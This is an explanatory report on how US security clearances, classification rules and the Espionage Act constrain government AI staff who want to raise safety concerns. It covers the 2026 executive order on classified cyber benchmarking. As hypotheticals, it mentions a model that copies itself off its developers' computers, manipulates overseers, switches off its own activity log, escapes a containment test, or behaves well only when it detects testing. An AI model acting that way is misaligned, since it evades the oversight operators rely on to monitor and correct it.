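# Raising AI safety concerns under a security clearance

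## Secret government work on AI and the staff who would raise concerns

Part of the United States government's work on artificial intelligence (AI) is secret. Intelligence staff are developing unpublished tests of how well commercial AI models can hack, and military staff run such models on closed networks. The engineers and analysts who do this work hold security clearances, and federal law limits what they may say about it and to whom, even when they think a system is dangerous. Cleared employees who speak out may face prison, in addition to the job loss or lawsuit that an employee of a commercial AI company may face.

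Technical staff in a secret AI program would probably see a danger before anyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the reasons in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Harm could begin while a model is still in training or while only its developers use it, for instance if the model copied itself off their computers or manipulated the people overseeing it. New abilities sometimes surprise developers, and progress may come in jumps that leave little time for warning. A secret program would also have no customers, journalists or outside researchers using the system and noticing what it did. Her argument rests on how developers build AI and on interviews with experts, not on a record of past cases, and it fits some programs better than others. When a company builds a model and then lends it to the government, the company's own staff see it first, though the cleared testers who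 come later may have results that the company never sees.

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. A security clearance is an official finding that a person may receive it, but under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person sees only the secrets their own task requires. An engineer with a worrying test result may therefore have no way to learn whether another team has found the same thing or whether leadership has already dealt with it.

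The most serious worry such an engineer might have is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it.

### Four ways to object

Someone who objects to secret work can do four quite different things, most of which people tend to call whistleblowing. Suppose an engineer at a government test site finds that a model switches off its own activity log.

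A staff member can dissent internally by telling the head of the program that testing should stop until someone explains the AI system's behaviour. Her concern stays among people cleared for the project, and she need not claim that anyone broke a rule, since she may just think that continuing is a bad decision.

She can also take the matter to an official the law names as a proper recipient, such as an inspector general, who investigates complaints about the government body he or she works in. This is whistleblowing in the legal sense. Whether the law then protects her from punishment depends on whom she told and what she reported. Evidence of a crime would normally qualify, but a disagreement about how much risk to accept might not. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the two routes separately for a similar reason: she wants a dissent channel to settle the disagreement itself, and whistleblower protection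 to keep people from being too frightened to use that channel.

If she gives the log to a reporter, she has leaked classified information to someone with no right to receive it. Good motives may affect how the public judges her, but prosecutors can still charge her.

Finally, she can resign in protest, as some employees of AI companies have done over military contracts. Resigning breaks no secrecy rule, but she is still bound by secrecy after she leaves. She may be allowed to say that she left over a safety concern but not what the concern was.

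### Executive Order 14409

The newest secret AI work comes from an order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a secret test and a voluntary access scheme. Defense was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

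The order calls the test a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that yields a score, and this one measures a model's advanced cyber abilities. The departments must also set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials. Read literally, the order lets the director choose the threshold itself, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes a narrower task, deciding which systems meet it. On either reading, one intelligence official makes the final decision. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

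Developers then choose whether to give the government access to their models. A company may ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It may then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which it may help officials choose. That limited release may come well before the public gets the model. Confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure terms apply to the government's access, so a tester at the NSA could be bound to secrecy both because the benchmark is classified and because the model is a company's property.

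Trump ruled out any mandatory licence. His advisers had fought over the scheme for months. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he cancelled a signing in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against a nearly identical draft, which had allowed the government 90 days.

Critics doubt that the scheme is as voluntary as it looks. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that a company can withhold its model but cannot refuse the label, or see and contest the benchmark behind it. The framework's text supports this, though the NSA would presumably have to wait for a release before testing a non-participating company's model. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect participation to become close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer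 national security scrutiny. The government had other ways to put pressure on companies that summer. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export-control order during the eight weeks when officials were drafting the framework.

The White House announced in early August that it had finished its AI framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework document is unclassified but unpublished. That difference matters to staff because the criminal law on secrets does not cover everything an agency wants to keep private. It is less clear whether companies have begun to hand over unreleased models. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency wanted access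 to "all the models", but Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that pre-release access had started.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends this secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so officials have little to hide about safety certification. In its view, the tests mainly give the government a head start on offensive and defensive hacking, which any state would keep private. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release but rejects secrecy this broad. She notes that export-control officials have for decades published plain thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their methods of assessment classified. Her comparison is persuasive about thresholds, which are what a worried insider would most need to discuss. If the NSA published its threshold,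 an employee who thought it too lax could argue the point in public without revealing how the agency tests. While the threshold stays classified, the employee cannot make that argument outside authorised channels without disclosing a secret.

The order also covers far less than the full range of AI dangers. The benchmark measures hacking ability, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a wider shift away from AI safety, meaning whether systems act in line with human values, and towards protecting AI from attack. The test was not built to detect loss of control, and the published order does not say where a tester who saw signs of it should report them.

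Meanwhile, public testing may be shrinking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, has published evaluations of Chinese models. In a June letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd cited press reports that the center had received an order to stop publishing its findings, and asked the White House to let it continue. The letter does not prove that the order was given.

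### AI models inside the national security agencies

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs military and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. He told them to make the most advanced commercial models widely available to their staff "without delay". If a commercial product does not suit a mission or its security needs, they may customise one or develop AI internally. He also asked for a plan for high-security computing centres and an AI test range, and for a classified annex within 90 days.

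Trump required every system that these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A cleared engineer whose system can no longer be monitored could therefore tell a superior that the program is departing from the president's policy, which is a stronger position than disagreement alone. She could not sue to enforce the policy, because the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

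Another clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can disable or materially alter a system that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The president wanted to stop companies from withdrawing a tool in wartime. The clause also means that a supplier's engineers who discover a dangerous fault cannot switch the model off without first persuading someone in government.

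The US government already uses commercial AI models for classified work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to move all such work away from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and had begun deploying advanced models tuned for military use. The move followed a dispute over safeguards in which Anthropic declined to relax some of its limits on military use, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA kept its own arrangement with Anthropic. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency was trying out versions of the company's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks and to judge how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian,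 North Korean and Iranian networks.

Much military AI use is not secret. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes an OpenAI product that the Pentagon approved in August for unclassified work. A soldier who sees that system misbehave has not ordinarily learned a classified secret. An analyst who sees a similar fault in a model on a classified network may well have learned one, because the task, the data and the network can all be classified even when the fault is common.

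### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The force coordinates federal policy and will not work as a laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and that its members include the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

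On 29 September, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the phrase in an official title does not mean that the office has, or is building, a system smarter than people. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that existing programs continued unchanged when the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November.

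STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, says that the force will probably review how people report AI breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. That could affect cleared staff directly, but a review of past incidents may not cover warnings about systems that have not yet failed. Frudd's list in The Epoch Times of the steps the force took at its first meeting includes a plan to carry out a voluntary safety accord with technology companies and a request to the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk, but no channel for staff concerns.

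### The proposal for a single government project

Some people want the government to go much further and build artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every kind of mental work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, referring to the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the recommendation and asks how such a project could be made less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. She suggests that a president might create one without nationalising any company, by using the Defense Production Act to direct companies' contracts and the supply of computing power until nobody else could train a leading model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows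 this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The programs of 2026 move away from a single central project. In NSPM-11, Trump complained of dependence on single vendors and told agencies to buy from diverse suppliers. He also allowed many agencies to develop AI internally, although he wants them to share what they build for use on several missions where possible. The Super Intelligence Force does not build AI systems.

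People in the existing programs, from the NSA's testers to contractors on the Pentagon's classified networks, already work under the secrecy duties of a clearance, the criminal law on disclosure, the inspectors general and the rules against reprisal (punishment at work for a lawful report). Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safety features such as a board with binding authority over training and a dissent channel for the technical teams, but for a project that was hypothetical when she wrote. If a president created such a project, its staff would start out under the same secrecy law as the NSA's testers, and any new protection would need a further decision by the president or Congress.

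## What a security clearance obliges its holder to keep secret

### The agreements a cleared person signs

Before an engineer in one of these programs sees classified information, she signs a contract with the government, usually Standard Form 312 (SF 312), the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement. The current Code of Federal Regulations still lists it among the standard forms for national security information. *Shattering the Silence* (Scher-Zagier, 2025) cites government figures for 2019, when nearly 3 million people held clearances and another 1.29 million were eligible for classified information but had no current access to it.

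The signer promises never to give classified information to anyone unless she has verified that the government allows that person to receive it, or has written permission to disclose it. The promise covers speech and unmarked papers as well as stamped documents. If she does not know whether something is classified, she must ask an authorised official before telling an outsider. She also signs over to the government any money she might earn from a forbidden disclosure. These duties continue after she leaves the job, usually for life, unless the government releases her in writing. Someone who breaks them can lose the clearance and the job, and may also have committed a crime.

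SF 312 also covers information that officials are still deciding whether to classify, so it could apply to a new safety finding that nobody has marked yet. The 2009 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Title 32 CFR 2003.20*) limits this risk by providing that a signer is not liable if nothing beyond "pure speculation" suggested that the information was classified or being considered for classification. An engineer who describes a fault in an unclassified chatbot therefore does not have to guess whether another office has classified a similar fault. She would have a much weaker defence if she had found the fault on a classified network.

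Staff who handle the most sensitive intelligence also sign a stricter agreement, Form 4414, which covers Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prepublication review* defines SCI as classified information that needs special handling because it involves or derives from particularly sensitive intelligence sources and methods. Form 4414 also lasts for life, and it adds a duty to show the government certain writing before anyone else reads it. A tester at the NSA would almost certainly sign both forms.

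Both agreements state that they do not alter an employee's existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report wrongdoing or a specific danger to public safety to an inspector general, or to use other whistleblower protections. The Federation of American Scientists reported in *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* that the paragraph stating this was new to SF 312 when the director of national intelligence revised the form in 2013. By 2009, regulations had already made similar wording part of every signed copy, so the revision mainly printed on the form what the law already provided. The paragraph gives the engineer no new right, so it does not extend whistleblower law to her safety concern if the law does not already cover it.

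### Prepublication review

Prepublication review is the duty to submit writing to the government for approval before publishing it. Under the SCI agreement, the duty applies to any text, even fiction, that contains SCI, purports to contain it, or describes activities that produce or relate to it. It applies even if the writer only means to show a draft to one unauthorised friend. The agency has 30 working days to respond.

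Some employers require more. The ACLU's page on *Edgar v. Haines*, a lawsuit it helped bring, says former intelligence and military personnel must seek approval before sharing anything about their government service, even if they never saw sensitive information. Scher-Zagier adds that the Department of Homeland Security, one of the departments setting up the secret AI test, requires review of writing about workplace issues even from staff who have signed no national security agreement.

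The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam. He had promised in 1968 to publish nothing about the CIA or its work without approval, and he signed a second secrecy agreement when he left in 1976. He never submitted the manuscript for approval, and the government sued him for breaking his promise. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government did not claim that the book contained classified information, so the trial judge did not let Snepp's lawyers explore whether it did.

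Snepp lost by six votes to three. The majority held that he breached his obligation by denying the CIA the chance to check the book before publication, whatever it contained, because a former officer who relies on his own judgement may reveal something whose importance only the agency can see. The agency's director had testified that foreign sources had stopped working with it because of books like Snepp's. The Court imposed a constructive trust, a remedy that treats a wrongdoer's profits as money held for someone else, in this case the government. The trust covered the advances, which totalled about $60,000 when the suit began, and future profits. The majority preferred this to punitive damages partly because a jury trial could have forced the CIA to reveal the secrets it wanted to protect.

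Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the agreement existed to protect classified information and that the government had conceded none was disclosed. He found no basis for the remedy in any statute, in Snepp's contracts or in the common law. The majority did assure authors that if they and the CIA could not agree on cuts, the agency would have to ask a court to block publication and would bear the burden of justifying the restriction.

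A former NSA tester with similar obligations who wrote a book arguing that the government's benchmark misses loss of control could lose her earnings from the book, even if every fact in it was already public. If she made the argument in an unpaid article, there would be no earnings to take, but the government could still ask a court to order her to submit future writing for review, as it did with Snepp.

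A Justice Department opinion on another agency's clearance rules interprets *Snepp* more narrowly. It concluded that courts would often refuse to enforce broad review rules against information already disclosed, or against the personal opinions of people who do not regularly have access to classified information. That might help a Homeland Security employee who works on unclassified AI policy, but it helps the NSA tester less because she sees classified results every week.

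Later legal challenges have failed. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute sued for five former public servants, arguing that the review standards were vague and overbroad. One of them, former Defense Department employee Mark Fallon, alleged that officials had cut passages from his book to spare the CIA embarrassment, according to Middle Tennessee State University. A federal appeals court ruled against them in June 2021 (Reporters Committee, *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*, 2020), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022 (Cert Pool docket, *Timothy H. Edgar, et al. v. Avril D. Haines*).

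### What officials may classify

President Barack Obama signed the current classification rules in December 2009, and no later president appears to have replaced them. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, publishes them as *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify, which only the president, the vice president, agency heads and people they designate possess.
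- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security.
- The official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

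The expected damage sets the level, from Confidential (damage) through Secret (serious damage) to Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage).

The order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They must also leave basic scientific research unclassified if it is "not clearly related to the national security". These rules give a worried employee only limited help. The ban concerns an official's purpose, so a report that embarrasses an agency can still be secret if its release would also help an enemy. Officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court.

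The employee can challenge the marking. Authorised holders who believe in good faith that a classification is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to object. Agencies must offer review by an impartial official or panel, protect the challenger from retribution and tell her that she may appeal to an interagency panel. She must keep the information secret while she waits. The procedure excludes documents that she must submit for prepublication review, so a former official in Fallon's position could not use it to contest cuts to a manuscript.

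### Alignment results, failed containment tests and scores

Suppose a government team discovers that a common training method teaches models to behave well only when they detect a test. This is an alignment result, a finding about whether an AI system does what its makers intend. The government produced it, and officials could call it a scientific matter relating to national security. But if the finding concerns models in general, it looks like basic research, and an official would have to explain why it is *clearly* related to national security. A finding that an intelligence agency's own analysis system has the flaw would be much easier to classify, because it would reveal a weakness that an adversary could exploit.

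A failed containment test, in which a model escapes its closed test environment, would usually meet the conditions for classification if it happened on a military or intelligence system. Attackers could learn from the test record how to defeat the barrier. The record could also show that managers ignored a warning, but the order would forbid classifying it to hide that. An outsider could rarely tell why the record was classified, since the officials who know are the ones who classified it.

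A score from the secret cyber benchmark that Trump's June order called for would reveal a system's capability, which is one of the subjects officials may classify. If a company runs a public test on its own model, the score is not classified, because the government has no claim on it.

The engineer's own warning can also be classified. People who summarise classified information must carry its markings into the new document, even if they have no authority to classify anything. A two-page memo about the model that switched off its activity log would therefore have the same classification as the log. The order also requires authors to mark which parts of a document are classified and, where practical, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum. She could then describe the general danger in an unclassified memo and put the system's name and the test details in the addendum,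 if the description revealed nothing classified.

Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that no single fact does. A list of minor failures across several agencies could meet that test by revealing a weakness that the government's systems share. Information that has never been officially released can be classified even after someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, but a senior official must take part in the decision for each document. Information also stays classified after a leak, so an employee who reads an accurate account of her classified project in a newspaper still may not confirm it.

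### Company research and the nuclear exception

Executive Order 13526 generally does not let the government classify a company's private research. If Anthropic or OpenAI discovers a dangerous behaviour using its own money and computers and no government information, the government does not own or control the finding, and the company did not produce it for the government. Work under a government contract can be classified, because the company produces it for the government.

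The June order requires intellectual-property protection for models that a company lends under it, which suggests that the models remain the company's. The NSA's test report belongs to the government, and officials can classify it. So the company's researchers might be able to publish a fault that they found independently, while an NSA tester who found the same fault would have to keep it secret. The same would apply to a company engineer with a clearance who learned of the fault from the NSA.

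Two older laws apply more broadly to private work. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. This data is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it, unless the government has removed it from the category. In 1979 the government invoked the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had never held a clearance. A federal judge granted an injunction, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the rule to be applied to private citizens.

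Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies may inspect patent applications, and if they conclude that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order can apply even if the government has no property interest in the invention. It lasts for up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor may claim compensation. A developer who applied to patent a new way of controlling or attacking AI systems could receive such an order. Most AI findings never enter the patent system, though, because companies keep them as trade secrets or researchers publish them.

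AI appears to have no general equivalent of Restricted Data. That category would cover the narrow case of a company whose model produced real bomb designs during a safety test, and the company could end up with nuclear secrets on its own servers. Export controls can restrict who receives a model, but they do not make a company's safety research classified. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump also directed agencies to guard the most advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. A company can protect its model from theft without its employees taking on the duties of a clearance holder.

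A president could rewrite the classification order to cover more of companies' work, but an executive order mainly governs the executive branch. Imposing secrecy on researchers who had signed nothing would probably take an act of Congress, and it would raise the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open. Section 3 of the June order also does not authorise mandatory government preclearance for publishing or releasing a new model. For now, AI researchers' secrecy obligations come mostly from agreements they sign, including government forms and their employers' contracts.

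### Compartments, colleagues and lawyers

Agencies enforce the need-to-know rule by dividing sensitive work into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. They add special access programs for information that they think ordinary safeguards cannot protect. An engineer's colleague may hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to know what the engineer is testing.

If a clearance holder saw a model switch off its log, she could not ask a team in another compartment whether a harmless software error might explain it. Her managers may have access to several compartments, and she would then depend on them to connect her result with other teams' results. Consulting an outside expert on deceptive behaviour in AI models would be even harder, since the expert would need a clearance, a signed agreement and an official decision that the government's work required the consultation.

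The same rule applies to lawyers, whose duty of confidentiality does not authorise them to receive classified information. Even a cleared lawyer needs an official finding of need to know. An uncleared lawyer can explain the general law but cannot hear the classified details on which the advice may depend. Agency lawyers may have the right access, but they represent the agency.

Scher-Zagier describes how far this control can extend. When Rachel Cuda, a CIA employee who had accused a colleague of assault, sued the agency in 2023, her lawyer had to get the CIA's approval of the complaint before filing it. The lawyer told Scher-Zagier that the CIA considered its own definition of sexual assault classified and made him remove it. This is one side's account, and the case did not involve technology. A lawsuit over a dangerous AI system would contain far more information that an agency could plausibly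 call secret.

### Insider-threat programs

In October 2011, after Chelsea Manning's leak of diplomatic cables, Obama signed Executive Order 13587. Defense Daily reported that the order required each agency to name a senior official responsible for classified information and to start a program to detect and prevent insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse their access. Under the national policy that followed, agencies monitor what staff do on classified networks and combine the results with personnel and security records.

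Software can flag someone who opens files outside her usual work, copies large amounts of data or searches for projects she is not part of. A spy might do all of this, but so might an engineer checking whether a dangerous fault had appeared before. If she opened another compartment's files, she would also be breaking the need-to-know rule. A flag does not prove her motives, but it can start an inquiry in which she must explain herself to security staff before she has told anyone about the fault.

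Obama's order says that the programs must not seek to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Senator Chuck Grassley still worried that agencies would use them against whistleblowers, and FBI officials who came to brief Senate staff on how their program avoided this walked out after ten minutes. The safeguard is also hard to apply, because monitoring usually records what an employee opened and copied before she has reported anything, so an analyst reviewing the alert may not know that she plans to make a lawful report.

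Cleared staff at private contractors come under similar scrutiny. The Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets out a rule, effective February 2021, for reporting certain activities, including foreign contacts. Security agencies then assess whether those activities pose a potential threat. AI safety is an international field, and the person best able to explain a strange result may work abroad. An engineer at a contractor who befriended that person might have to report the relationship even if they discussed only published papers.

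## When disclosing defence information is a crime

Breaking a secrecy agreement is not in itself a crime. To send a cleared employee to prison, prosecutors must prove that she violated a criminal statute, and Congress has never passed one that covers every unauthorised disclosure of classified information. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) describes a patchwork of laws that apply depending on what the person disclosed, who received it and what she intended. Prosecutors mostly charge leakers under the Espionage Act of 1917.

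### The elements of the offence

The most important provision for leakers is section 793 of the federal criminal code, part of the Espionage Act. Subsection (d) covers people who lawfully have national defense information, the Act's term for the secrets it protects. Under it, an employee commits an offence if she wilfully gives a document "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it.

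The same subsection covers spoken information, but prosecutors must also prove that the speaker had reason to believe the information could be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. In the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, that condition follows the word "information" and not the list of physical items before it, which includes documents, photographs, plans and notes. Courts have generally applied the condition only to information, so it is easier to convict someone for handing over a document than for describing its contents.

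Subsection (e) applies to people whose possession is unauthorised. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance may still fall under it if she takes a report home or opens a file from a compartment she does not belong to. The difference between subsections (d) and (e) matters most if she keeps a document without showing it to anyone. Under subsection (d) this is a crime only if she fails to return the document when an authorised official demands it, while subsection (e) requires no demand.

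Each count carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors can charge each document as a separate count. The same maximum applies to people who conspire to break these rules, once one of them acts on the plan, and to anyone who loses a document through gross negligence. Prosecutors have ten years from the offence to obtain an indictment, twice the usual federal limit.

### What counts as national defense information

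The Act does not define "national defense". The Supreme Court interpreted the term in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), a case about a Soviet agent who bought the contents of naval intelligence reports from a civilian investigator in California. The reports mostly concerned the activities of Japanese people in the United States, and the defendants argued that such material was too innocuous to count. The Court disagreed and read the term broadly to include the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness". It left the jury to decide whether particular reports fell within that definition.

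The Court also held that the law protects against another country's gain as well as American loss, even if that country is not an enemy. An engineer who privately warned an allied government's AI testers about a dangerous flaw could therefore be giving a foreign nation an advantage, even if the engineer hoped to protect both countries.

*United States v. Morison* (1988) made the test more precise. Samuel Loring Morison, a civilian analyst in naval intelligence, sent *Jane's Defence Weekly* three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction and two-year sentence, rejecting his argument that Congress had meant the Act for spies and not for people who inform the press. The trial judge had told the jury that the government must have held the material closely, and that its disclosure must be potentially damaging to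 the United States or potentially useful to an enemy. Prosecutors did not have to prove actual damage.

Classified information and national defense information therefore overlap but are not identical. An unmarked test log can qualify as national defense information, and a defendant can argue that a document stamped classified does not. Mulligan and Elsea note, however, that courts tend to defer to the executive branch on the question. A classified report on how to make a military AI system ignore its operators would almost certainly qualify. The defence would have a stronger argument if the report repeated a weakness that the model's developer had already published, since the government could hardly claim that this information was closely held.

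### Wilfulness and "reason to believe"

Courts read "wilfully" in section 793 to require more than meaning to do the act. Morison's jury had to find that he acted with a bad purpose to disobey or disregard the law. A cleared employee who attached the wrong file to an email would not meet that standard, though she might be accused of gross negligence. A decision to break the law counts as a bad purpose even if the employee does not want to hurt anyone.

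*United States v. Rosen* (2006) concerned Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, lobbyists for a pro-Israel organisation who had allegedly learned secrets in conversations with a Pentagon official and passed them to journalists and Israeli diplomats. Judge T. S. Ellis ruled that prosecutors must prove the lobbyists knew that the information related to the national defense, that the recipients were not entitled to it and that the disclosure was illegal. Because the secrets were spoken, he also read the statute's phrase "reason to believe" to require a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. He required no such purpose for documents. He wrote that a person who gave classified documents to the press, knowing that this was illegal, could be guilty even if she thought of it as an act of patriotism.

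That reading would help an engineer who talked about a dangerous model because she wanted it fixed, but relying on it would be risky. In 2009 an appeals court reviewing other rulings in the case expressed concern that Ellis had added a burden not in the statute. Prosecutors dropped the charges soon afterwards, so no jury applied his test. In the 2012 case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, another judge in the same court required less. According to Mulligan and Elsea, she ruled that prosecutors need only prove that the speaker had reason to believe the information was potentially damaging. If the speaker has a clearance, a jury can largely infer this from the information's classification.

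### Why motive rarely reaches the jury

None of the elements of the crime concerns the public good, so a judge can exclude evidence about it as irrelevant. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. At his trial in 1973, his lawyer asked him why he had copied the documents, but the prosecution objected and the judge did not let him answer.

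A defendant might instead claim necessity, the argument that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bailey* (1980), a case about escaped prisoners, that this defence fails if the defendant had a reasonable legal alternative. Prosecutors would argue that she could have gone to the inspector general. If she had already done so and been ignored, she would have a better argument, but she would still have to persuade the judge that the danger was imminent and that telling a reporter would avert it.

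Secrecy rules make a public-interest argument even harder. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a defendant must notify the government before using classified information at trial, and the judge decides whether it is relevant. The judge may also let prosecutors replace a document with a summary. A defendant who wanted to show jurors how badly a containment test had gone might therefore be unable to show them the test record.

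A defendant's best opening is to argue that the disclosure could not have hurt the country, which lets in some evidence about its content. But this defence suits trivial secrets better than alarming ones. If a model can escape its test environment, the evidence that the public needed a warning may also show that an adversary could use the information. The Act does not let a jury weigh the public's need for a warning against the potential damage. Mulligan and Elsea found that, as of May 2023, no leaker had won an acquittal on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure.

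Judges may consider motive at sentencing. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who leaked documents about drone strikes, told his judge he had acted out of conscience. Prosecutors wanted at least nine years, and he received 45 months.

### Related criminal statutes

Section 798 is the most important for the NSA's testers. It covers classified information about codes, code-breaking equipment and communications intelligence, which is intelligence gained by intercepting other people's messages. The maximum sentence is also ten years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a disclosure could cause harm, and courts have refused to let defendants argue that the information should not have been classified. A report on how an AI model helps the NSA break into foreign communications could easily fall under this section, but one on the same model's work with army supply records would not.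 In 2010 Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI linguist, was sentenced to 20 months in prison under section 798 for giving a blogger classified transcripts.

Keeping documents can be a crime even if nothing is leaked. Under section 1924, an official or contractor who knowingly removes classified documents and intends to keep them in an unauthorised place faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors also use section 641, on theft of government property, which carries up to ten years.

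The Atomic Energy Act has its own penalties for disclosing Restricted Data. Someone who discloses it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can receive a life sentence. If she doesn't intend either but has reason to believe the data will be used for one of those purposes, the maximum is ten years. A current or former government employee or contractor who knowingly gives Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, without such intent or reason to believe, faces a fine of up to $12,500. A tester whose AI model produced a workable design for a nuclear bomb component would therefore face different rules from a colleague who tested the model's hacking skills, though prosecutors could consider the Espionage Act in both cases.

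### What happened to people who went to the press

| Person | Disclosure | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg, analyst at the RAND Corporation | Gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers in 1971 | Espionage Act, theft and conspiracy, with a possible 115 years | The judge dismissed the case in 1973 |
| Chelsea Manning, Army intelligence analyst | Sent the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010 | Espionage Act, theft, aiding the enemy and other military charges | A court-martial acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her of most other charges and imposed 35 years; President Obama commuted the sentence, and she left prison in 2017 |
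| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Gave journalists documents about NSA surveillance in 2013 | Section 793(d), section 798 and theft | No trial; he went to Russia in 2013 and became a citizen in 2022 |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | Mailed the news site The Intercept one report on Russian election hacking in 2017 | One count under section 793(e) | Pleaded guilty; 63 months |
| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst and later a contractor | Gave a reporter documents about drone strikes | Four secrecy counts and one of theft | Pleaded guilty to one Espionage Act count; 45 months |

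The judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg because of government misconduct. People working for the White House had broken into his psychiatrist's office, and the FBI had recorded him on a wiretap and could not produce the records. The judge did not decide whether the Act covered Ellsberg's conduct, so the case does not protect others who copy secret reports.

Winner's case is a better guide for a technical employee. She released one document about a real threat to one news organisation, and received what was then the longest sentence a civilian federal court had imposed for a leak to the media. Most defendants in her position plead guilty, because at trial they would face up to ten years on each count and could not raise a public-interest defence. Some prosecutions fail. The one against the NSA official Thomas Drake ended in 2011 with a plea to a misdemeanour.

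### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

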